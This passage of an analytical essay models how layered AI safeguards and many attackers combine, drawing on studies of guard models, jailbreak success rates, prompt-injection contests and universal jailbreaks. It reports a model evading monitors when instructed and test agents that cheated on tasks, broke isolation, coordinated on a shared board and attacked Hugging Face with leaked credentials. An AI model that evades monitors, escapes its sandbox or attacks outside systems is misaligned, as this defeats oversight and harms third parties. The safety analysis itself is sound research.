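Other developers use similar parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, list an input filter, a "guard model" that judges requests or answers, sometimes a probe that reads activations, and sometimes a change to how the model picks its words.

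OpenAI chooses and pays for nearly all of Astra's layers, so free riding mostly disappears. No separate party runs the refusal training and could put in less effort because the classifiers are good. Some free riding remains when another firm builds a product on the model and leaves out its own filter because it trusts OpenAI's. Otherwise, OpenAI has to decide how to divide its effort among the layers, like the person with 16 units of effort to place.

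Engineers call stacking safeguards defence in depth. They often compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours this approach over relying on one method, because no single safety technique guarantees enough safety. It also examines whether different techniques share the same failures, like slices with holes in the same places.

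### From breach probabilities to the three rules

Suppose an AI service has two layers of safeguards. A filter lets through one harmful attempt in ten, and the model fails to refuse two in ten, so their breach probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past both.

If the failures are independent, the model refuses eight of the 10 attempts in every 100 that the filter lets through, so the breach probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Resistance is minus the natural logarithm of a breach probability, so the resistances of independent layers add. The filter's 2.30 and the refusal layer's 1.61 sum to 3.91, and e^(−3.91) is 0.02. Under total effort, Ada and Ben's server failed with probability e^(−F), where F was the sum of their efforts. Independent layers therefore follow the total-effort rule, with resistance in place of effort. OpenAI's new training raised the refusal layer's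 resistance from 0.89 to 2.47 in the jailbreak tests.

Suppose that every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past the refusal layer. Engineers would call such failures nested. The refusal layer then stops nothing that the filter hasn't already stopped, and the breach probability is 0.1. The pair's resistance is 2.30, the larger of the two layers' resistances. The best-shot rule therefore applies, as it did for the two locks on the front door of the two-door house.

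One successful layer is enough to stop an attack in both cases above. Florêncio and Herley call a bank's fraud checks best shot for this reason, but the rule for a stack of AI safeguards also depends on whether the layers miss the same attempts.

The weakest-link rule applies when the attacker can choose between routes. Suppose the firm also offers the model through a second product but forgot to turn on the filter there. The first route has a resistance of 3.91 and the second has 1.61. The attacker takes the second, so the breach probability is 0.2. The rule takes the minimum resistance over complete routes, so a weak layer does no harm by itself as long as every route that includes it also has strong layers.

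One set of machines can fit any of the three rules, depending on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the 13 root servers of the Internet's domain name system. An attacker who has to guess a different, well-chosen password for each server needs 13 times the effort. If the attacker finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, breaking into 13 takes little more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting a single server can quietly subvert the whole set, the attacker only has to break into the easiest one.

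### Layers that partly overlap

Most pairs of layers probably fall somewhere between independent and nested. For two layers that face the same attempt, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact breach probability:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' breach probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and positive if one layer's failure makes the other's more likely. If p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, the square root is 0.12, so P = 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

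A correlation of 0.3 gives a breach probability of 0.056, nearly three times the figure for independent layers. The highest possible correlation here is ⅔, because the refusal layer fails twice as often as the filter and must sometimes fail alone. At ⅔, the refusal layer fails whenever the filter does, and the breach probability is 0.10. Correlation can also be negative. At −⅙, the two layers never fail together, so the breach probability is zero.

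The same correlation weakens strong layers more than weak ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, two versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in a million uses, but Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". With a correlation of 0.3, the two would fail together about once in 3,300 uses, 300 times as often as independent versions would. The second version then adds 1.2 to the resistance instead of the 6.9 it has on its own.

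### Where the next unit of effort should go

Suppose one more unit of effort halves the breach probability of whichever layer receives it. The table shows the whole system's breach probability before and after.

| Case | Now | Filter improved, 0.1 to 0.05 | Refusal layer improved, 0.2 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (total effort) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
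| Nested (best shot) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second route without the filter (weakest link) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the layers are independent, the developer should improve whichever is cheaper to improve. If they are nested, only the filter is worth improving. If there is an unfiltered second route, work on the filter is wasted until it covers that route too, and switching it on there would cut the breach probability from 0.20 to 0.02. A developer who confuses the last two cases spends the whole unit on the wrong layer.

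With a correlation of 0.3, halving either layer's breach probability removes only about a third of the breaches. The developer could instead keep each layer's breach probability the same but change what one of them looks for, so that the two less often miss the same attacks. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the overall breach probability to 0.032, which is better than either improvement in the table.

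### Why layers fail on the same attacks

Two layers can fail together even if neither affects the other. Littlewood and Strigini show this for intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. On one specific attack, two systems may well fail independently. But if the same kinds of attack are hard for both to detect, they will miss many of the same attacks.

In the example with the filter and the refusal layer, suppose one attempt in four is difficult. The filter catches every ordinary attempt and misses 40% of the difficult ones, so it misses 10% of all attempts. The refusal layer misses 8% of ordinary attempts and 56% of difficult ones, or 20% overall. Within each kind of attempt, the two fail independently. Only difficult attempts can get past both, so the breach probability is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.056, the same as when the two layers' failures have a correlation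 of 0.3.

The general equation is

P = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Q_A and Q_B are the two layers' average miss rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their miss rates for a particular attack. The covariance, cov, is positive when the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. Here it is 0.036.

The two layers that perform best individually don't always make the best pair. Suppose the developer replaces the refusal layer with a classifier that misses 40% of ordinary attempts but only 10% of difficult ones. On its own, the classifier looks worse than the layer it replaced, since it misses 32.5% of all attempts. But combined with the filter, it lets through 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 1%, compared with 5.6% before. Independent layers with the same average miss rates would let through 3.25%. If attackers made only difficult attempts, the old pair would let through 22% and the new one 4%.

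Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that holds even if the layers aren't independent within each kind of attack. For any kind of attack, the two layers can't both fail more often than the better one fails. The limit is 0.10 for the old pair and 0.025 for the new one. Calculating it requires miss rates for each kind of attack. You can't tell from an average such as Astra's 91.5% whether the classifiers would have caught the other 8.5%.

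If designers only keep the teams building each layer apart, so that one team's mistakes don't spread to another, the best they can hope for is that the layers fail independently. Requiring the teams to use different methods could, at least in theory, make the layers fail together less often than independent layers would. The most ambitious option, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", is to make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program found strongly correlated failures, though several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one.

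#### Judges and rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for AI agents, which are models that carry out actions such as changing a database. Each layer decides whether to let a proposed action run. One layer is a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others are language models acting as judges. Yang tested the layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a layer should have blocked.

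The fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% would have got past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got past both, a correlation of about 0.43.

Yang converts such results into a number of layers by dividing the stack's resistance by the average resistance of its members. Two independent layers score 2, and the filter and refusal layer score 1.47 at a correlation of 0.3. When referrals to a human count as catches, pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, while a judge and the rules scored between 1.80 and 2.13. The score measures how little the layers overlap, not how much they stop. All four judges together scored 1.79 but missed 5 of the 560 cases, while the rules and a single judge missed between 2 and 10, depending on the judge.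 Using judges from a different vendor brought no clear benefit.

Yang also added cloud-computing patterns to the rules, which cut their miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. The new patterns caught none of the cases that any group of three judges had missed. The effort went into failures the judges already covered, but it would have looked like a success in a test of the rules alone.

The result comes from a test in which no attacker tried to get around the layers. Someone who knew the rules' patterns could write an action that matches none of them, and the rules missed 52.9% of one set of cases they didn't target. Yang found no sign of correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but could not establish that they fail independently.

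### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker who knows the defence. They point out that "failing together" can refer to three quantities: whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each, whether a single prompt gets past both, and how often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack. The correlation formula requires the second. Two safeguards could each let through every harmful request while no single prompt got past both. The first measure would then show perfect agreement, but the formula would give a breach probability of zero.

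They tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using two attacks and 100 harmful requests. They ran every test three times. The first attack was an automated search that tried a median of 720 prompts per request. In the second, another language model read the target's replies and reworded its own prompts, with a median of 24 tries. The last column shows how often each safeguard led the system to refuse harmless requests, measured on 100 that resembled the harmful ones.

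| Safeguard | How it works | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model alone | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Guard model | A separate model judges requests and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs slightly altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
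| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations midway through the model | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags unusual text without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Refusal prompt | Standing instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Five of the seven made no clear difference to the first attack. The likelihood filter shows why earlier tests may have looked better, because it blocked every prompt that contained one ready-made string of odd text but none of the fluent prompts that the search produced.

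#### Which requests get through

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and measured the correlation between which harmful requests got past one safeguard and which got past another. It was between 0.488 and 0.646 in the fifteen pairs without the guard model. Because the attack is partly random, they also ran it three times against the unprotected model and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this by only 0.026, while the three comparisons between runs differed among themselves by 0.094. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than repeated attacks on the unprotected model, so the high correlations may not reflect weaknesses that the safeguards share.

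Much of the agreement between safeguards comes from differences between the requests. Vicuna answers some harmful requests readily and resists others, whichever safeguards surround it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. This is the effect of difficult attacks in Littlewood and Strigini's equation. It accounted for only 48% of the correlation under the second attack, and 34% on Llama-2, another small model from 2023 that refuses more readily.

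This result doesn't mean the safeguards are independent. They still failed on many of the same requests, and the experiment can't show whether particular pairings of safeguards caused those shared failures.

In their test of single prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the attack's final prompts through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1. Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through on almost every prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts, because otherwise a safeguard that does nothing looks like one that fails in the same way as another safeguard.

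#### Attacking the whole stack

Finally, they attacked complete stacks. With all seven safeguards in place the first attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to mean anything. They also ran the other six without the guard:

| Stack | Measured success | Requests that beat every member separately | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
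| Six safeguards, no guard model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

No pair did better than its stronger member, as the best-shot rule predicts. This is weak evidence for best shot, though, because each pair included at least one safeguard that was useless against this attack. A useless safeguard adds nothing to the total, so the total-effort rule predicts the same result.

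The six safeguards together had an attack success rate of 0.57, somewhat better than the 0.65 of the best one alone but worse than the 0.47 a developer would have estimated from the separate tests. Multiplying the six success rates, which gives about 0.14, would be wrong even if the safeguards were independent, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals and the product would count them six times. On Llama-2, the first attack got through all six in 6.3% of attempts, against a predicted 1.3%, and through the strongest one alone in 5.3%.

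#### A guard that depends on the attack

The guard model let through 3% of the first attack's attempts but 19% of the second's, although the second tried a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flags the stock phrases in the first attack's prompts as signs of a jailbreak, whereas the second attack rewords the request until it looks harmless.

They stress that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed against the unprotected model too. The guard cut the first attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03 and the second's only from 0.22 to 0.19. The two attack searches ran separately and the second was small, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a developer who tested only the first attack would think this layer nearly solved the problem.

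#### Small, old models

These figures come from two models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller and older than the systems that companies deploy now. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the weakly protected Vicuna because nobody can measure how safeguards fail together if they rarely fail. Their method therefore works worst on the strong safeguards that matter most in practice. Their tests used one set of 100 harmful requests and covered single messages, not long conversations or agents.

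Another language model graded whether each answer was harmful, and it sometimes gave a different grade when asked again. One of the two researchers checked 618 of the answers without seeing the grades. Using those labels instead lowered the agreement between runs from 0.620 to 0.594, and still no pair of safeguards stood out. We can infer little about a system such as Astra from the exact rates. The finding that separate tests were misleading about the whole stack is more likely to carry over, because the error comes from measuring the parts one at a time.

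### What extra layers cost

A harmless request has to get past every layer too, so each layer can add false refusals. Suppose the filter refuses 5% of harmless requests and the refusal layer refuses 10%. If these refusals are independent, the stack refuses 14.5% of harmless requests. If the refusal layer also refuses every harmless request that the filter does, the total is only 10%. Ideally, the two layers would miss different attacks but refuse the same harmless requests.

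When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 requests were refused by at least one of them. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Independent refusals would have totaled 81, so the overlap between the safeguards' refusals did not lower the stack's total. Two of the safeguards change what the model is answering. One adds instructions and the other alters copies of the request, and together they lead to refusals that neither causes alone. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, 90% of another set of 400 harmless requests were expected to go unanswered, but the stack refused 398 of them.

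Against the first attack, adding the six extra safeguards to the guard lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts but also refused every harmless request. The unprotected model had already refused half of those requests.

OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and warns that they will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

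### Routes around the stack

An attacker who can choose between methods of attack has something like a choice of routes, because the same layers offer a different resistance to each method. The guard model and the refusal prompt give an example. Against Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, their resistances were 3.5 and 0.3. Against the second they were 1.7 and 2.7. With the guard alone, the attacker would choose the second attack and succeed 19% of the time. If the failures of the two are nested for each attack, using both gives

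min(max(3.5, 0.3), max(1.7, 2.7)) = 2.7,

which is a breach probability of 0.07. This is the formula for the house with two doors. The refusal prompt was useless against the first attack and would still be the better place to spend effort once the guard is there. Nobody tested this particular pair, and the second attack might do better against the prompt with more tries. An attacker also has to find out which method works, and how quickly he does so is a separate problem.

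Astra has more obvious routes to harm. OpenAI distinguishes harm by people who misuse the model from harm by the model acting without authorisation. Account checks may stop a criminal but do little about a model that goes beyond its instructions for an honest user. For that second kind of harm, OpenAI relies first on training the model to respect limits, and then on classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

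These two layers may not fail independently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If the training failed and the model had a reason to hide what it was doing, the monitors would be relying partly on evidence from the model they were checking. Against that, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules in the first place, and the evasion came from tests in which the model was told to evade.

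OpenAI also opened one route on purpose. Defenders need a model that can find security flaws, so OpenAI gave a small group of testers, and later members of a programme called Daybreak Blue, cyber capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. Refusals that would obstruct this work can't fully apply to them, so OpenAI has to compensate with other layers, such as checking who gets access and monitoring what they do with it. If a criminal could take over a tester's account, the 91.5% refusal rate for ordinary users would be little help.

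## How do the efforts of many attackers add up?

The success rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured are for one attacker with a limited number of tries. A company that releases a model faces many attackers, who may work alone, copy one another or wait for someone else to find a way in. Whether their efforts add up determines how much more dangerous a million attackers are than a hundred.

### When every attempt counts

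Suppose each attempt has the same breach probability, q, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is 0.00001, one attempt in 100,000 gets through on average.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who makes 10,000 attempts before release will therefore probably miss a weakness that the public will almost certainly find in a million attempts afterwards, even though the safeguards are the same. The developer would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it before release.

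A test can produce no breaches by luck. If q were 0.0003, thirty times higher, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 10,000 attempts failed. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that q is no higher than 0.0003. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 300 breaches.

This is the total-effort rule applied to attackers. Each attempt adds −ln(1 − q) to a running total, and the probability that the safeguards hold is e raised to minus that total. It makes no difference whether a thousand people try a thousand times each or one program tries a million times. Attempts of different quality add up too, so someone whose attempts are ten times as likely to work is worth about ten ordinary attackers. (Attackers who want money may stop long before a million attempts, because mass attacks have to pay for themselves.)

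### When only the best attacker counts

Some breaches may need an idea that most people won't have no matter how often they try. The best-shot rule then applies to the attackers, so whether a breach happens depends only on the skill of the best one.

Suppose attackers' skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the best attacker in a group is likely to be, and the chance that at least one member exceeds a given level of skill.

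| Attackers | Expected best | Chance that someone is above 4 | Chance that someone is above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | almost 100% | 25% |

Increasing the number of attackers from 10,000 to a million raises the expected best by only one standard deviation. A developer who makes the safeguards one standard deviation harder, from 4 to 5, can therefore face about 110 times as many attackers at the same risk. Under total effort, the developer would have to divide q by 110 to do the same.

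The last two columns use the same formula as before, with q now standing for the share of people whose skill exceeds the threshold and N for the number of people. A thousand more attempts by someone below the threshold therefore achieve nothing, but one new person might get in.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

As attackers are added, the best one improves slowly if skill follows a bell curve, because extremes are very rare. The best improves faster with distributions where extremes are more common. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this on queries to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make it. They used a small sample to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

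A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get an answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, which is a breach probability for one wording. They could calculate it for a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

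Their method comes from extreme-value statistics, the study of record highs and lows, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. It takes the ten most dangerous queries in the sample and fits a straight line to the way danger rises with rarity. In terms of resistance, the line means that the resistance of the most dangerous query in n falls as a power of n:

resistance = C·n^(−k),

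where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a resistance of 8 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a resistance of 4. Then the line predicts 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000. The breach probabilities are 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%, so a query that almost never works in a small test becomes one that works more than a third of the time in a large one.

Jones and colleagues compared the extreme-value forecast with one that fitted a bell curve to the same scores. Across samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the extreme-value forecast of the worst query was off by a factor of about 50 on average, and the bell curve by about 250. The extreme-value forecast was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve 72%. Under a bell curve, each tenfold increase in queries adds less danger than the one before, but in the real data the growth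 in danger slowed less than that. The table of attackers' skill may therefore understate the danger, although a model, not people, wrote these queries.

They also forecast how often a model would give at least one harmful answer if it answered each query once. This is the total-effort formula with a different q for every query. The risk was sometimes high even though no single query was likely to work, so a developer who searched only for a reliable jailbreak would miss it. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a breach probability of 0.00003, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

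In one of their experiments, a tester with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. In one case the better model wrote more dangerous queries, and the danger of its worst query rose faster with the number of queries, but the cheap model still produced a worse query by writing ten times as many. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. This rose to 79% when the two results differed more than a hundredfold.

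Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Such a forecast can estimate what many more attempts of a known kind would find, but not what a new kind of attack would find.

### Copying, publishing and waiting

#### Copied attempts

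Many attackers copy prompts from elsewhere, and these copies add little to the chance of a breach. The effective number of independent attackers is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of a breach. If a million attempts consist of 20,000 prompts used 50 times each, and a copy always gets the same result as the original, the effective number is 20,000. With q at 0.00001, the chance of a breach is then 18%, compared with almost 100% for a million independent attempts.

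Copies help a little against a model that answers differently each time. Suppose a good prompt works half the time. For q to stay at 0.00001, one prompt in 50,000 must be good. Fifty tries will almost certainly reveal a good prompt, so the chance of a breach is about the chance that at least one of the 20,000 prompts is good, which is 33%. The effective number of attempts is then about 40,000, still only 4% of the actual number.

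#### Published successes

Publishing a working attack method doesn't change the chance of a first breach, but it lets more attackers succeed. Suppose a thousand attackers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a working method. If they keep their methods to themselves, one succeeds on average. If whoever succeeds publishes the method, there is still a 63% chance that somebody finds one, but then all thousand can use it, so the average number of successful attackers rises from 1 to 632.

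The developer can also read the publication and may fix the weakness before many people have used it. Attackers who want a method to keep working therefore have a reason to keep it secret, which limits how many others can use it.

#### Free riding among attackers

If attackers expect someone else to publish a method, they have less reason to look for one. This is the same free riding that Ada and Ben faced under best shot, but among attackers. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, analysed contests between groups in which only the largest effort in each group counts and every member of the winning group enjoys the prize. They proved that in any equilibrium at most one member of each group makes any effort. There is always an equilibrium in which that member is the one who values the prize most, but there may be others in which the member who values it most does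 nothing.

Suppose two attackers, Cleo and Dan, want to get into a system. Success is worth 100 to Cleo and 250 to Dan, and both benefit if either gets in. Keeping them out is worth 100 to the defender. As in Clark and Konrad's lotteries, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If Cleo does the work, she and the defender both spend 25 and the attack succeeds half the time. Dan then gains 125 on average without doing anything. His best alternative is to spend 54 himself, which would raise the chance of success to 68% but leave him with only 117 on average, so he leaves the attack to Cleo.

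In another equilibrium, Dan does the work and Cleo waits. Dan spends 51, the defender spends 20, and the attack succeeds 71% of the time. The danger to the defender depends on which attacker acts, and a third attacker who also preferred to wait would not increase it.

This result holds only if everyone knows the others' values and they settle on who acts. Strangers online may instead duplicate one another's work or all wait for someone else to act, as defenders might under best shot.

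### What public competitions found

Companies and governments now pay crowds to attack AI models. Most of the large competitions test AI agents against "prompt injection", in which an attacker plants instructions that lead the agent to act against its user's or operator's wishes. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

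The organisers then kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the contest. One attack per behaviour broke between 20% and 60% of the 44 behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour broke nearly all of them on most models. If the same behaviours broke every time, ten attacks would have broken no more than one did. If each attack were an independent draw with a 20% chance of success, ten would break 89% of behaviours, and with a 60% chance they would break almost all. The results are closer to independent draws, which supports the total-effort model, but only for an attacker who already has a stock of attacks that worked on some model.

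Some of these attacks needed almost no work to reuse. One template had a slot for the harmful task, so its writer had already done the difficult part for anyone who could read it. By filling in the slot, the organisers broke 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

#### How much a few people contributed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest with a harder goal. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a file. They had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

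The contest's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. A common measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares, gives the equivalent number of equally active people. Here that number is at most 64, so the headcount of 464 greatly overstates the effective size of the crowd.

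If the 50 people who tried most were also the 50 who succeeded most, their attempts worked about as often as everyone else's. The total-effort model would explain this better than the best-shot model, because these people would have had more successes by making more attempts. But the two groups may only partly overlap, and some participants may have chosen harder targets.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Independent attempts would produce this pattern, and it suggests that neither attackers nor ideas were running out. However, successes against some models rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective strategy then and reused it.

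The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, show why assuming a steady success rate can mislead. About 0.5% of 12,000 attempts on it succeeded. Spread evenly over its 37 scenarios, that is 324 attempts for each. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, each scenario would have had an 80% chance of being breached at least once, and about 30 of the 37 would have been breached, but only 13 were. At that rate, fewer than 90 independent attempts per scenario would be expected to produce 13 breached scenarios. Part of the gap is probably because some scenarios were harder or received fewer attempts, and this calculation can't separate those effects from copying.

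#### How far one success travels

The best-shot rule fits the most widely useful attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks that used the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios came from a single participant, so four people out of 464 supplied most of the attacks that others could reuse with little change.

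Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they often worked on other weak models.

Under total effort, the 276 attacks from Qwen in this test should have had some effect against any model, but they had none against Opus. The same attacks do add up against the weaker models, so how attackers' efforts combine seems to depend on the strength of the target. More attempts produce more breaches when most attackers have some chance, but when only a few methods work at all, the people who find them matter most.

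Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Dziemian and colleagues also switched off the companies' filters, showed attackers the whole conversation and let most models answer without a reasoning stage, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks work.

Prizes also make a contest different from a crowd on the Internet. The 2025 competition paid out from a pool of $171,800, with money for the first breaches, for speed and for the number of successes, so anyone who waited for others to find a method would miss much of it. The contests therefore show what a crowd can find when its members have little reason to free ride.

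### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks expert attackers to look for universal jailbreaks, reusable methods that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, they had found one for every system tested. In two tests on biological misuse, with models released six months apart, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

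In the 10-minute test the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the 7-hour test the experts had to invent an attack. Some of the fortyfold increase therefore comes from no longer being able to free ride on somebody else's discovery, because the 10 minutes leave out the hours that the original discoverer spent.

Attack times also vary by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times differ by company too, so one average is a poor guide to the effort needed to attack a particular model.

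A jailbreak that takes experts seven hours could fit either the total-effort rule or the best-shot rule. If experts search at random and find a jailbreak every seven hours on average, forty of them working for an hour each would have a 99.7% chance that at least one succeeded, so effort would add up across people. If the attack instead takes seven hours of steps that each depend on the one before, forty people working separately for an hour would find nothing, and success would depend on whether anybody had the skill and patience to finish. AISI could tell these cases apart by giving separate teams the same AI model and comparing how long each took.

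The record of success on every system is better evidence for best shot, because a small group of skilled people has been enough each time. Such a group succeeded again with a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, and the danger from novices depends mostly on whether an expert publishes a jailbreak.

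### Seven hundred agents on one message board

The best-documented case of attackers pooling their effort is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to reconstruct the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

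The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal package store. One agent began leaving messages in the store, and within a few hours more than 50 others were reading and answering them. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used this message board over the following days.

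#### One agent's find, everybody's attack

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the Internet and posted them to the agents' board. Early the next day, it found that it could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data by uploading a dataset. Another agent reproduced the trick and posted its version, and hundreds stopped their other work to try it. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

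The breakthroughs were best shots, because one agent made each of them and all the agents could then use it through the board. The attack as a whole was also partly a weakest-link problem, because it needed several steps in a row and one unsolved step would have stopped it.

Pooling findings is most useful for attacks that require several steps. Suppose an intrusion has four steps and each agent has a 10% chance of solving each one, independently. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four. If twenty agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.2%, and with 700 it is about 7%. If the twenty share what they find, they need only one agent to solve each step, and their chance rises to (1 − 0.9^20)^4, or about 60%, far higher than for the 700 working separately.

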